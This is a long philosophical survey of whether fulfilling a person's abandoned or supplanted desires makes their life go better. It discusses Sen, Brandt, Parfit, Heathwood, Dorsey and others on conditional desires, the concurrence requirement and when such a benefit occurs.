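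A desire theorist can reply that Sen has described how people deliberate, while the desire theory is about what makes their lives go well. Someone who loves carpentry thinks about the wood and the tools, not their own desires, and the work may still be good for them because they love it. This is a fair defense of the theory for present desires. To extend it to past desires, the theorist must also explain why a past love of the work should still make it good for the person.

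Sen allows that other people's desires can give us a reason to help them get what they want. Their desires may show what they value, or we may care about their happiness and know that getting what they want will make them happier. Neither reason normally applies to an abandoned desire, since the person may no longer value the thing and may not enjoy it. Sen also notes that in a few activities, such as satisfying curiosity or making love, desire is part of the activity itself. In these cases an old desire seems to count for nothing, because a curiosity that has gone can't be satisfied.

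Sen's distinction is most useful when someone has stopped wanting a thing but still values it. He saw nothing odd in a person saying they still value something they never got but have learnt to be happy without. He also thought that defeated people often lack the courage to desire what better-placed people want with confidence. Their lack of desire may show a lack of hope and a fear of disappointment. So if the user gave up medicine because they couldn't afford the fees, their new contentment with carpentry is weak evidence that they no longer think medicine worth doing. If they gave it up after a month on a cancer ward, the evidence is stronger, and they have probably stopped valuing medicine as well as wanting it.

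This doesn't make the old desire itself a source of welfare. Two women might be equally poor, overworked and ill, and equally resigned to it, though one hoped for an education as a girl and the other never dared to. Sen's complaint about deprivation applies to both, because he thought a standard of living depends on what a person can do and be. The first woman's old hope is evidence of what she might value if she felt free to, but having had it doesn't by itself make her life worse than the other woman's.

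People's values change as well as their desires. For example, a person can stop believing that a religious life is worthwhile after years of trying to lead one. The distinction between desiring and valuing doesn't settle whether living as they once thought best would do them any good. But it does remove from the debate cases where the person never really changed their mind about what was worthwhile.

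### Utility as a measure and utility as the good

Sen also distinguishes two ways of using utility. We can treat it as the valuable thing itself, for example if we think only pleasure is good. Or we can use it to rank other things, such as the goods a person owns. Economists often move between the two without noticing.

In Sen's example, a person has one bundle of goods in the first period and a different bundle in the second. Their tastes stay the same, so in both periods they prefer the second bundle, but they get less utility from everything in the second period. Suppose in the first period they get 8 from the first bundle and would have got 10 from the second. In the second period they get 6 from the second bundle and would have got 4 from the first. If we use their preferences to rank the bundles, they are better off in the second period, because they have the bundle they prefer. If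 utility is itself the good, they were better off in the first, when they got 8 instead of 6.

The ranking of bundles works only if the person's tastes are fixed, an assumption stated openly by the economist A. C. Pigou, whom Sen quotes. Once tastes change, the method doesn't show which ranking to use. The user ranked medical school above the workshop at eighteen and below it at twenty-two. Someone who treats utility as the good itself can still ask how much of it each life contains, if we can compare amounts at different times. Brandt's happiness theory uses utility in this way, which helps explain why changing desires were less of a problem for it.

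### Preferences of different kinds

Brandt assigned numbers to the son's desires for a bicycle and for a lexicon, and a desire theorist would do the same for a religious conviction. Sen and Williams call this "reduction". Utilitarians treat interests, ideals, aspirations and desires as preferences that differ only in strength. Sen and Williams object that we don't relate to all of these in the same way. Any sane person can criticise or give up a mere preference. Criticising one's own ideals is more puzzling, because an ideal is partly a preference about which preferences to have.

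This may explain why the old conviction of the man who asks for a priest on his deathbed seems harder to dismiss than the student's lost interest in Greek. For most of his life the man didn't want a priest and didn't want to become someone who would ask for one, whereas the student may never have cared whether his interest would last.

Sen and Williams also distinguish between requiring that someone desire a thing before it can be valuable and measuring its value by the strength of the desire. They point out that if a theorist accepts only the requirement, something might be very valuable while someone wants it a tiny bit, and worthless as soon as the desire reaches zero. The medical school place would keep its whole value as long as the user felt any of the old ambition, then lose all of it when the ambition was gone. A theorist who measures value by strength avoids this sudden drop, because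 the value of the place fades along with the ambition.

Many economists define utility by what people choose. On that approach, the user's choice of chemistry at school might count as a reason for sending them to medical school. Sen and Williams think this gets things backwards. It makes sense to choose something because it is the most valuable option, but "whatever I would choose" hardly answers the question of what is most valuable. Sen adds that people choose things for many reasons besides their own good, such as national pride or the benefit of a great-aunt. The user may have chosen chemistry because their family wanted a doctor. Sen and Williams allow that being able to choose may be important, but that is a reason to let the user choose again at twenty-two, and it adds no value to what they chose at eighteen.

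### Well-being and agency

Sen's point about motives leads to a distinction he develops in his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*. He considers people from two perspectives, well-being and agency, and argues that neither can be reduced to the other. Well-being here means welfare. Agency concerns a person's pursuit of whatever goals they value, including goals that don't benefit them.

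Suppose a woman campaigns for fifteen years to reopen a railway line, then moves away and loses interest. The line reopens without her knowing. It is hard to see how this improves her life, but we can more easily think of it as a success for her as an agent, because she set out to do something and it happened. If that is right, some of our sympathy for old preferences may come from thinking about people's achievements rather than their welfare. This fits well with Brandt's remarks about following a dead person's will.

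However, agency doesn't settle which of a person's goals count. If the woman now thinks the railway was a waste of public money, it's unclear whether its reopening is a success or a defeat for her. Her earlier efforts succeeded, but she no longer values the result. The problem of dates that Brandt found in the desire theory therefore also arises for agency, even when agency is separated from well-being.

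### Does a partial ranking meet Brandt's demand?

With a partial ranking, we can tell which of two acts would benefit a person more, as Brandt demanded, when one act is at least as good as the other in every respect and better in some. Otherwise, the two acts are left unranked.

Sen and Williams argue that being unable to rank two options may be frustrating but isn't irrational. Their example is Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't tell which is better. The ass was wrong to refuse both, since starving was clearly worse than eating either one. On their view, a rational chooser only needs to pick an option that isn't worse than any other available.

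On Sen's plural account, past desires can determine whether the father choosing a birthday present gets a definite answer. On the earlier figures, the lexicon is ahead both on the son's desires at the time and on the total from his birthday onwards. If those are the only components, the father should give him the lexicon. If we add the son's desires before the birthday, the bicycle is ahead on that component and the father may give either. The account still rules out giving the son something he has never wanted and won't enjoy. Brandt would probably have found this too little help, since a utilitarian has to compare acts that affect millions of people, and dominance would leave most of those acts unranked.

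But Brandt's happiness theory gives a complete ranking only if happiness comes in comparable amounts. His graph has a single vertical axis for how happy someone is. Sen suggests that happiness may itself be a list, with different components for different states of mind, and then there would be no single amount to plot. Brandt puts quite different pleasures on one scale by how strongly a person wants each to continue. Someone who is eating a steak, talking to a friend and listening to music could tell, if all three stopped, which they most wanted to continue. This works well for pleasures felt at the same time, but less well for those felt years apart, where Brandt had to rely on memory. Sen and Williams similarly argue that utilitarianism in general gives a complete ranking only if we can compare gains and losses between people precisely enough.

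It may also be possible to keep several kinds of utility and still maximise. Riley (2008), in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, rejects the common assumption that maximising requires a single kind of utility. He favours a version in the spirit of John Stuart Mill that uses several kinds and ranks them by order instead of amount. That would be closer to what Brandt wanted, but a theorist would still have to say whether fulfilling an abandoned desire is one of the kinds that count.

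A partial ranking has a further drawback for someone who makes decisions over many years. Suppose the user is a hospital carpenter and is offered a place at medical school. The doctor's life isn't inferior, so they may accept. Later they get the chance to leave medicine for an ordinary workshop, which isn't inferior to being a doctor, so they may accept that too. Each move was permissible, but they end up with a life that is worse than the one they started with and better in no respect. To avoid this, they would have to compare each new offer with both the life they are leading and the lives they have already turned down.

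## Do most old preferences lapse by their own terms?

Desire theorists would have less to explain if most abandoned preferences had already expired by the time anyone could fulfil them. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, proposed that many do expire. Suppose that in the afternoon a woman wants to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like swimming then. If by moonrise she would rather stay indoors, getting her into the water does her no good. Parfit called such desires "implicitly conditional on their own persistence" and thought we could obviously ignore them once they were past.

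He thought this was true of many desires in one large class, those we expect to enjoy fulfilling or to be upset about not fulfilling. Once such a desire is gone, we no longer enjoy getting what we wanted or feel upset about missing it. So we naturally want the desire fulfilled only if we still have it at the time.

Other desires don't depend on the person still having them. In one of Parfit's examples, a passenger on a train hears a stranger describe her ambitions and fears, and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will soon fade, but he wants her to succeed even after he has stopped caring. The clearest cases are wishes about what happens after one's death, because someone who doesn't believe in an afterlife can't make such a wish depend on still having it then. Parfit also wrote that from the age of seven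 to twenty-four, he wanted above all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else.

### What the condition does

Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the general form of a persistence-conditional preference: I prefer now that something should happen tomorrow, given that I then prefer it. He also mentions a weaker condition, that I haven't acquired a conflicting preference by then. The two versions give different results for Gary, who wanted at twenty-one to live in Japan and at thirty doesn't care either way. His old wish has lapsed on the first version, because he no longer wants to go. It is still in force on the second, because he has no wish to stay away, and so the posting fulfils it. Anyone who uses Parfit's proposal to explain why Gary doesn't benefit therefore needs the first version. On the second, a preference lapses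 only when someone turns against what they wanted, like the man who comes to dread his birthday skydive.

It is hard to say how the condition fits into the desire. If the swimmer wants it to be true that she either swims or no longer feels like it, then losing interest is one way to get what she wants, and she could fulfil any number of such desires just by ceasing to have them. If she instead wants both to go on feeling like a swim and to have one, then losing interest frustrates her desire, which also seems wrong.

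Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley avoid both results by treating a desire as a relation between a person and two things, an object and a condition. If the condition fails, the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated, but cancelled. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post on their article, gives the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. A desire theorist could then say that a cancelled desire benefits no one, because it can't be fulfilled, without claiming that desires stop counting just because they are past.

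Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, argues that these cases don't require a third category. In one example, Tom is hungry, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. It seems wrong to say that the meal satisfied his earlier desire. If he goes to bed without eating, it seems equally wrong to say that his desire was frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley conclude that it was cancelled. Shaw replies that "satisfied" has several meanings. In one sense, the meal satisfied Tom's desire because he wanted to eat and he ate. In another sense, food satisfies hunger only by ending it in the normal way, so the meal didn't satisfy Tom's hunger, which had already ended. A pill that erased his hunger wouldn't satisfy it in this sense either.

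This is a problem for the desire theorist, because the usual definition of fulfilment is the first one, which only requires the desired event to occur. If Shaw is right, Tom's meal fulfils his old desire in the sense that matters to the theory. The theorist then can't say that there was nothing left to fulfil, and has to explain why fulfilling the desire was worthless.

Shaw also suggests defining a conditional desire as one that gives nobody a reason to fulfil it once it is past, whereas an unconditional desire continues to give a reason. The swimmer's desire is conditional in this sense. Alice's wish to have David Bowie's music at her funeral is unconditional, since it gives her executor some reason to play it. This definition avoids a problem with the simplest one, which says that a conditional desire is for something wanted only in so far as one wants it. That is trivially true of every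 desire. But Shaw's definition is less useful for deciding whether old preferences count, because we must already know that a past desire gives no reason before we can call it conditional.

### How common are conditional desires?

Parfit offered examples and a general explanation, but no evidence about how many desires are conditional. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that many are. On Parfit's account, an ordinary wish for a swim is really a wish to swim if one wants to at the time, and this seems a complicated thought for most people to have.

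The objection is less convincing if a desire is a disposition, as Brandt thought. A man who arranges a fishing trip may never think about his future desires. But if he would be pleased to hear that the trip is going ahead, and not at all pleased to hear that his friends will drag him along even if he has lost interest, then his desire is conditional on his still wanting to go.

Rønnow-Rasmussen also doubts that the old desire is always gone, since a stronger new desire may merely outweigh it. This doubt is harder to answer. A person still has a desire that is outweighed, so the condition that it persist is met, and Parfit's proposal gives no reason to ignore it.

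Fading desires raise a similar problem. The son in Brandt's example still wants a bicycle at twenty, though less than he did as a boy. So even if his boyhood desire was conditional, the bicycle's 130 points from before he turned nineteen still count in the whole-life sum. To remove any of them, we would have to suppose that at nine he wanted a bicycle only as much as he would want it later, which is a very odd condition to attribute to a child.

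Rønnow-Rasmussen also wonders why Parfit concentrated on desires that we expect to enjoy fulfilling. Parfit's own history suggests that this expectation is an unreliable guide to whether a desire is conditional. As a boy he longed to be a poet, and he presumably expected to be happy if he became one and disappointed if he didn't, yet he insisted that this desire was unconditional.

### Asking the earlier self

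A better way to sort desires comes from Parfit's example of a man who spends fifty years trying to save Venice and paying into a preservation fund. His strongest desires throughout are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours, and he wants both to happen even if he later stops wanting them. We can ask of any desire whether the person, while they had it, would have wanted it honoured after a change of heart. If not, the desire lapses when they lose it. We need the answer they would have given while they had the desire, since someone who has already lost interest will usually tell us to ignore it.

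A dinner booking is normally an easy case. Suppose a user reserves a table at a fish restaurant three weeks ahead, but on the evening would rather stay at home. If asked when booking, the user would almost certainly have said that they wanted to go only if they still felt like it. But if the dinner was for a friend's birthday, they might have wanted to go however they felt. In that case, the wish to celebrate with the friend would remain even though the wish for fish had lapsed. An assistant that had stored only the time and the restaurant couldn't tell which kind of booking it was.

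Career ambitions vary more. Many eighteen-year-olds who hope to study medicine would be appalled at having to do it if they came to prefer carpentry. Others would answer as the young Parfit did. The answer may also depend on what causes the change. A user might have wanted their parents to ignore a loss of nerve after a failed exam but accept a decision made after a month on a cancer ward. That ambition lapses only if the user gives it up for a reason they would have accepted when they held it. An ambition can also have several parts. The wish to practise medicine may lapse while the wish for one's home town to have a doctor does not, and somebody else could fulfil that wish.

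A vow is usually meant to hold even if the person's wishes change. Suppose a woman vows at twenty to give a tenth of her income to famine relief for the rest of her life, because she expects to become less generous. She wants the money to go even if she later resents it, just as the sceptic who feared weakening on his deathbed wanted his family to refuse him a priest. Her vow may have unstated exceptions, such as the charity stealing the money, but a change in her own wishes isn't one of them. Whether the vow obliges her to pay is a separate question from whether paying makes her life go better.

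Hardly anyone is asked such questions at the time, and people can answer them badly. A teenager who loves medicine may say "make me do it anyway" because they imagine their older self as lazy, not as a contented carpenter. Even a carefully considered yes shows only that the person wanted the thing regardless of what they might want later, not that getting it would do them any good.

### The desires that remain

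Some unconditional desires may be irrelevant to welfare for other reasons. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, discusses an appendix in which Parfit returned to the stranger, this time giving her an apparently fatal disease. She is later cured, but the passenger never learns of it. Parfit found it implausible that her recovery made the passenger's life better. He suggested counting only desires about one's own life, a version of the desire theory he called the Success Theory. It excludes the wish for the stranger's recovery and a mere wish that Venice survive, but includes the campaigner's wish to be one of the people who saved the city. Heathwood thinks the restriction goes too far, because a team's victory seems good for a devoted fan even though the fan's desire is about the team.

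Parfit considered a different reason for ignoring desires that depend on ideals. If the campaigner comes to believe that Venice isn't worth saving, he can reasonably disregard his old desire, because it rested on a judgement he now rejects. Parfit made an exception for people who regard their own change of mind as a corruption. Parfit's argument doesn't require ideals to be conditional, and many aren't. In an example he quotes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years' time. The young man may think those later values worthless, and so want his present ideals to guide him even after he has abandoned them. The argument also applies to his future desires, since he already rejects the judgements they will depend on. But it concerns what it is rational for someone to do. A theorist who used it to settle what is good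 for a person would have to explain why the person's present judgement should be decisive.

Some old desires remain after all these exclusions. Parfit stopped wanting to be a poet without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. He came to care about other things, as people often do, since nobody can care strongly about everything worth caring about. His old desire was about his own life, was never conditional, and wasn't based on any judgement he had since rejected.

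The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks fulfilling a desire like this makes someone's life better, according to the University of Oxford's abstract for *Past Desires and Well-being*, a talk Kazunobu Narita gave at a 2013 conference there. Bruckner agrees, and the view is natural for anyone who accepts that we can benefit from things we never experience. Narita argued that desire theorists must reject Baber's view.

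Parfit's example provides one argument for Narita's conclusion. If fulfilling his old ambition would still benefit him, he has a strong self-interested reason to write poems in middle age, since being a poet was what he most wanted for seventeen years. Parfit thought most of us would find this hard to believe. It also conflicts with the idea that things we don't care about can't benefit us. Baber could reply that Parfit did care about being a poet, because he longed for it throughout his youth. This reply is consistent, so the example doesn't refute Baber's view. But anyone who gives this reply must say that having cared about something in the past is enough for it to benefit us now.

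Rejecting Baber's view need not commit us to ignoring the wishes of the dead, even though their desires are past too. Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead* examines an argument that starts from Parfit's claim that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and concludes that it doesn't matter how events after our deaths affect our desires. Luper finds that the argument equivocates, so Parfit can accept the claim without accepting the conclusion. Parfit himself also considered an obvious difference between the two cases, which is that death ends a desire without the person having changed their mind. The campaigner who dies still hoping to save Venice never stopped caring about it, unlike the one who finds a new passion. Luper nevertheless ends with doubts about Parfit's original claim.

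## Who benefits, and when, if an old preference is fulfilled?

Some old desires, such as Parfit's youthful wish to be a poet, never had a condition attached. A desire theorist who doesn't want them to count needs a rule that excludes them whatever they were about. Heathwood proposed such a rule, the concurrence requirement, in reply to Brandt's challenge. Under it, getting what you want benefits you only if you get it while you still want it.

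### Wanting something while getting it

Heathwood imagines that all his life he has wanted rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday. A week before the birthday, his taste changes and he wants easy listening instead. If all his desires count equally, decades of wanting rock outweigh a week of wanting something else, so we ought to play him rock. Under the concurrence requirement, only the desires he has while the music is playing count, so we ought to play easy listening.

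The requirement compares what he gets each day with what he wants that day, so it also gives the expected answer in his other case, where he wants pushpin for one more day and poetry from then on. If he has forty years left, poetry gives him what he wants on about 14,600 days and pushpin on only one.

Heathwood had stated the idea a year earlier, in a passage that Dorsey quotes. He says that if he wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when he no longer wants it, his desire was not satisfied. This departs from the usual definition of fulfilment, but we could make the same point by saying that fame fulfils the old desire and does him no good.

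Heathwood's preferred theory also requires a present desire, but it counts believing that you get what you want instead of actually getting it. Your welfare rises each time you want something and believe it is so, and falls each time you want something and believe it isn't, in both cases by the strength of the desire. The beliefs and desires can be about any time. On this theory it was good for the man to spend decades expecting rock on his birthday, and in the last week it is good for him to expect easy listening. His old preference therefore contributed to his welfare through what Heathwood calls "optimistic anticipation", but playing rock on the day would add nothing. In the other case, poetry is again better for him, because on nearly every day of his life he will want it and believe he has it.

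Heathwood analyses pleasure in the same terms as welfare. On his account, you are pleased that something is so when you want it for its own sake and believe that it is so. He once craved Froot Loops, a cereal he had loved as a child, and found them far too sweet. He got what he had wanted but lost the desire at the first bite. He never wanted the taste while believing he had it, so it gave him no pleasure. If he is right, his theory of welfare is a form of hedonism, as he says himself. A desire theorist who adopts his theory to answer Brandt ends up close to the happiness theory that Brandt had moved to. She also has to give up the idea that being mocked without knowing it is bad for you, unless she requires the beliefs to be true. Even then, an unsuspected betrayal only takes away a good.

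Paul Forrester's *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (2023) likewise combines the concurrence requirement with a condition about the person's awareness. The two fit together well because, if welfare depends on a person's state of mind, it is natural to look only at what they want and believe at the time. Theorists who think events can benefit people who never learn of them have a harder time defending the concurrence requirement.

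### What the concurrence requirement leaves out

Desires about other times are an obvious difficulty for the requirement. Heathwood admitted that he hadn't made clear whether a present desire about the future or the past could ever meet it, and he didn't pursue the question because he preferred his other theory. On the plain reading, a desire for something next year does the person no good this year but does some good next year if they still have it then.

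A desire first formed after the event it concerns can never meet the concurrence requirement, because the person didn't have it when the event happened. Choo describes Helen, who sang karaoke at university without caring how well she did it. At fifty she takes up singing seriously, looks at old photographs and hopes that she sang well. Choo thinks that if she did, this is good for her at fifty, even if she never finds out. To separate the desire from any advantages that good singing brought her at the time, he compares two lives with the same good singing and the same results. In one, the older Helen wants to have sung well, and in the other she doesn't care. The first life seems better to him. Under the concurrence requirement the two lives are equal, since in neither did she have the desire while she was singing.

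Choo acknowledges that not everyone will share this reaction. Ben Bradley, a philosopher who defends hedonism, made a more general complaint, which Dorsey repeats. Many of our desires are about the future, so a theory that ignores them leaves far less welfare at any given moment than we expected. Choo answers that the number of desires a theory ignores doesn't settle whether it is correct. If a drug made everyone nearly indifferent to the present, fulfilling their few remaining desires about the present would still benefit them. The complaint also overstates the loss, because a person who looks forward to a holiday usually still wants it when it arrives.

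Dorsey's more serious objection is that the requirement is arbitrary. Desire theorists accept that a father can benefit from his children's success without hearing of it. If the event can happen outside his experience, Dorsey asks, why must it happen while he has the desire? Choo makes a similar argument about physical distance. If a man in Singapore wants his wife, an astronaut on the moon, to be faithful, her infidelity would be bad for him despite the distance. Choo concludes that a gap in time shouldn't matter either. Bradley once used an argument of this kind but later dropped it because we speak of being well off at a time but never at a place. Choo replies that this concerns where we locate a benefit and doesn't settle whether a desire and its object can be far apart.

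A defender of the requirement has a better answer than Bradley's. The husband in Singapore still cares what his wife is doing, whereas the man who no longer likes rock music doesn't care about hearing it, and that seems to be why playing it does him no good. This explains why he gains nothing on his birthday, but it doesn't show that he gained nothing earlier, when he did care.

In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, Moreno (2025) uses a small table to show what the requirement leaves out. The person in the example lives adventurously when young and quietly when old, and at each age has feelings about both periods.

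| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self's attitude | 10 | −5 |
| Old self's attitude | −3 | 7 |

The philosopher Krister Bykvist counts only the 10 and the 7 when judging how well each period goes, a rule he calls diagonalism. The concurrence requirement has the same effect here because it drops the −5, the young person's dislike of the life they will later lead and enjoy.

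Moreno thinks the rule is attractive because we misread such numbers. Someone who loves grapes but expects to dislike them in old age probably doesn't care whether their older self gets any. Their liking for "grapes at seventy" means only that they would enjoy grapes now. If the −5 is like that, we should ignore it, because it isn't an attitude to old age. But a young person may hate the thought of ending up in a quiet suburb. Then the −5 is a real desire that goes unfulfilled in old age, and Moreno sees no reason to ignore it when judging how well the person is doing when young. This explains many everyday cases well, and it fits Parfit's point about conditional desires.

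The requirement also gives no weight to how long someone wanted a thing before getting it. Suppose two women each publish a first novel on the same day and want this equally, though one has wanted it for thirty years and the other for a week. Under the requirement, publication benefits them equally that day. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that simple versions of the theory misjudge fleeting and long-standing desires, as well as desires that vary in strength.

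### Making the past go better

Dorsey concludes that a fulfilled desire benefits a person at the times when they have the desire, no matter when the desired event occurs. He argues for this time-of-desire view by ruling out the alternatives. In his example, a man wants in 2010 to climb Everest, but the climb repels him by the time he makes it in 2012. If his earlier desire made the climb good for him in 2012, he would have benefited at a time when the climb repelled him. Desire theorists can hardly accept this, because they reject objective-list theories largely for allowing benefits that a person doesn't care about. Dorsey also rejects, as arbitrary, the requirement that the desire and the desired event occur at the same time. The remaining option is that the climber benefited in 2010, when he wanted to make the climb.

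The climb therefore made an earlier part of his life better and the later part worse, because from 2011 he wanted not to go. If the desire and the aversion were equally strong, and we count each year once, one year of wanting the climb and two of dreading it leave him worse off overall. But if he had wanted it for ten years before he changed his mind, the same calculation would favour forcing him up the mountain. Dorsey welcomes the general idea that longer-held desires matter more, because they affect more of a person's life, though that idea brings back the problem Brandt found in adding up desires over a lifetime.

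Bruckner reaches a similar view, starting from the observation that satisfying a desire often takes time and that our well-being improves throughout that time. Someone who wants to sail round the world, for example, gets what they want over many months. If we accept this, he argues, we should also accept longer gaps between an event and the welfare it affects. But the sailor usually still wants to sail during the voyage, so the example is better evidence that a benefit can last for months than that it can reach back to when the person had a desire they have since lost.

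Bruckner also argues that facts about the future can already satisfy a desire. In Choo's illustration, Eve wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and she will be. It is already true in 2025 that she will get what she wants, so Bruckner would say that she benefits in 2025. The 2013 blog post *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* also favours dating the benefit to the time of the desire, if benefits need a date at all. It suggests thinking about what we do for a person's sake. If someone carries out a plan you have forgotten, it is fairly natural to say that they do it for the sake of the person you were when you made it.

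### Can later events change how well someone was doing?

Many people will find it incredible that a climb in 2012 could make the climber better off in 2010, partly because this would seem to require causes to work backwards. Bruckner denies that it does, and points out that later events often determine what an earlier event was. A shooting becomes a killing only if the victim dies, perhaps weeks later, but the death doesn't alter the path of the bullet. Similarly, the climb can make the climber's 2010 desire successful without changing anything he felt that year.

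Choo isn't persuaded that benefits work like killings. An academic whose university will approve her tenure next month doesn't have tenure now, and in 2025 Eve similarly doesn't have what she wants. He adds that if it's enough that Eve will be pregnant, it should also be enough that she will want to be. It was already true in 1999 that both would happen, so she would have benefited then, years before she had the desire, which is absurd.

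That last argument is weaker than it looks. Choo says that anyone who treats the desire and its object differently has to explain why, but he accepts a principle of Dorsey's that seems to supply the explanation. According to the principle, nothing benefits you at a time unless you want it at that time, because otherwise you wouldn't care about it. Eve wants the pregnancy in 2025 but didn't want it in 1999. The comparison with tenure is more persuasive, though it shows only that some statuses have to wait for the event that confers them. An act's status as a killing doesn't have to wait, and neither example shows which kind of status a benefit is.

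Bradley's example of Kate, a pianist, makes the oddity more vivid. She gives up most of September to practise and plays superbly at the end of the month. We would say that her sacrifice is rewarded at the concert. On the time-of-desire view, the concert makes early September better, so it may not have been a sacrifice at all. Dorsey replies that Kate still gave up evenings with friends, and that early September was worse for her on the whole if she wanted those evenings more than she wanted the concert to go well. If she cared more about the concert, he doesn't find it strange that her success made those weeks worthwhile. The weeks didn't feel any better, but a desire theorist who allows benefits that nobody feels can't object to that. Bruckner similarly blames some of the resistance to his view on hedonistic intuitions.

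This defence works well against the charge that Kate felt no benefit in early September, but it helps less with another case that Dorsey discusses. At thirty a man wants never to get Alzheimer's disease, and he keeps that desire until the disease destroys it. In one life he falls ill at fifty and in another at seventy-nine, and in both he dies at eighty. His desire is frustrated for twenty years in the first life and forty-nine in the second, so the first life seems better in this respect, although he is ill for twenty-nine more years. Dorsey answers that such a man would normally also want any illness to be short, and that the disease would frustrate many of his other desires. Those replies show why the early illness is worse overall, but Dorsey also finds it not so implausible that the second life is worse in one way, because it frustrates a longer-held desire. Yet the man is healthy during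 the extra years of frustration, and it is hard to see how they make the second life worse in any way.

Researchers who measure well-being have a different reason for concern, because they treat a person's answers and circumstances in a given year as evidence of how that person was doing that year. If the climber's welfare in 2010 depended on what he did in 2012, no survey in 2010 could have captured it, however thorough. King (2020), in *The Good of Today Depends Not on the Good of Tomorrow*, argues that well-being at a time does not depend on the future, relying partly on the assumptions of such research. A desire theorist could reply that surveys measure only part of welfare. She already believes this, because surveys can't detect secret mockery either.

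Bradley also argues that how good a period is for someone should depend only on what happens in it. Dorsey thinks this mixes up two questions. The year of the climb may be a good year because of the climb, and yet be good for the climber at an earlier time, when he wanted it. Moreno similarly distinguishes how well off a person is during a period from how good the period is for them. In the table above, the young self's row adds up to 5, which is how well off the person is during youth, while the youth column adds up to 7, which is how good that period is for them. So people may disagree partly because they are answering different questions about the same year.

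### What does the person gain now?

Even if the past can improve, the carpenter who once wanted to be a doctor may ask what that has to do with them, since the place at medical school makes nobody better off today. On Dorsey's view, the carpenter does benefit, but at eighteen rather than now.

Dorsey tests the time-of-desire view with someone who wants very much to play the organ at a later date but, when the date comes, slightly prefers not to. On this view, playing would benefit them in the past more than it would harm them in the present. If people have reason to make their whole lives go as well as possible, this person ought to play. That seems wrong, which gives critics an argument against the view.

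Dorsey answers that the critics have relied on a bias towards the future. We seem to care more about future benefits than past ones. Suppose that hedonism is true and time travel is possible. You could read a book of knock-knock jokes tomorrow or send it to yourself at twelve, when you would have laughed harder. If the bias is reasonable, you should keep the book. We would still think that laughing at twelve was good for you, but conclude that self-interest tells people to pursue present and future benefits rather than the highest lifetime total. By the same reasoning, the organist can leave the organ alone. Dorsey doesn't commit himself to the bias, but argues that anyone who relies on it can't also insist on maximising the lifetime total.

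The answer is consistent and makes the view much less alarming. Bruckner calls his thesis "really quite innocuous" once we understand it properly. But the answer leaves supplanted preferences with very little practical importance. The medical school place would improve the carpenter's life at eighteen but give them no self-interested reason to accept it. Only someone who cares equally about all times of life would have to take the old ambition into account as a matter of welfare.

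The bias also has the strange effect that someone can have a welfare reason to make a plan but none to carry it out. In his 1979 book, Brandt mentioned a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday, and said that we needn't attend to such a wish. Dorsey thinks the boy probably wants the ride only if he will still want it at fifty. Even if the boy doesn't attach that condition, his parents should expect him to prefer a quiet evening by then. But if his father knew that he would be indifferent, Dorsey thinks the father would have a reason to arrange the ride, since it would benefit the boy at six. Suppose the father arranges it and can cancel on the day. By then the only benefit of going ahead lies forty-four years in the past, so a father with the bias has no welfare reason to keep the booking.

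### Other dates for the benefit

The remaining theories differ over cases where a desire and its object never overlap in time. We can compare the theories using the date of the desire and the date of its object. Gary wanted at twenty-one to live in Japan but no longer cared when he went at thirty, so his desire came first. Helen sang at university and wanted at fifty to have sung well, so the object came before the desire.

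| View | When Gary benefits | When Helen benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrence requirement | Never | Never |
| Time of desire | At twenty-one | At fifty |
| Time of object | At thirty | At university |
| Later time | At thirty | At fifty |
| Fused period | At both dates taken together | At both dates taken together |
| No-future time-of-desire | Never | At fifty |

Fulfilling a supplanted preference can benefit someone on every view that assigns a time to Gary's benefit. According to Choo, Baber holds that the benefit occurs when what the person wanted happens, and accepts that events can therefore benefit people after their deaths or before their births. Baber also accepts that Helen benefited from singing well at a time when she didn't care about it.

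Eden Lin's later-time view avoids the result about Helen. He argues that a person can't benefit until every necessary condition for the benefit has been met, just as a baby who will one day have children isn't yet a parent. The benefit must wait for whichever comes second, the desire or its object. Lin regards this as the best option for a desire theorist who thinks we can benefit even when the desire and its object don't overlap in time, though he doesn't endorse the view himself. It does allow a person to benefit from a supplanted preference after losing it, so Gary benefits in Japan from a wish that no longer means anything to him.

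Forcehimes (2019), in *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits*, shows that it is hard to say how large such a benefit would be. Suppose that on Monday you start wanting your country to hold the most Olympic gold medals ever, and you lose interest after Wednesday. Your country holds the record from Tuesday to Friday. On Lin's full account, you benefit on all four days, including the two after you lost interest. If the desire has a strength of 12, we might divide 12 units among the four days, giving 3 a day. But if you had died at midnight on Wednesday, the same total would fall on two days, giving 6 a day, so your death would have made Tuesday better for you.

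We might instead award all 12 units on each of the four days. Forcehimes imagines a five-year-old who reads about space travel and forms a very weak desire, of strength 1, that we are not alone in the universe. In the example, other beings do exist. If the child keeps the desire and lives to seventy-five, the desire brings over 25,000 units of welfare, counted daily. If the child loses the desire the next day and never thinks of it again, the benefit still continues for life, because the other beings go on existing. This result is especially bad for anyone who hopes that old preferences might count for a little, since a day's whim would count for as much as a lifelong wish. The time-of-desire view avoids this result because it ends the benefit when the desire ends.

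Duncan Purves proposes that Gary would benefit over a combined period, made up of his early twenties and his years in Japan, but at no time within it. He compares this period to a class that meets on Mondays and Fridays, or a football match with a break at half-time. Fulfilling the preference Gary gave up would still do him some good. Choo objects that part of a class takes place on Monday and part on Friday, so we would expect part of the benefit to fall in each part of Gary's combined period. He also doubts that Gary wants to live in Japan during the combined period, since enjoying only the first half of a match doesn't mean that you enjoyed the two halves taken together.

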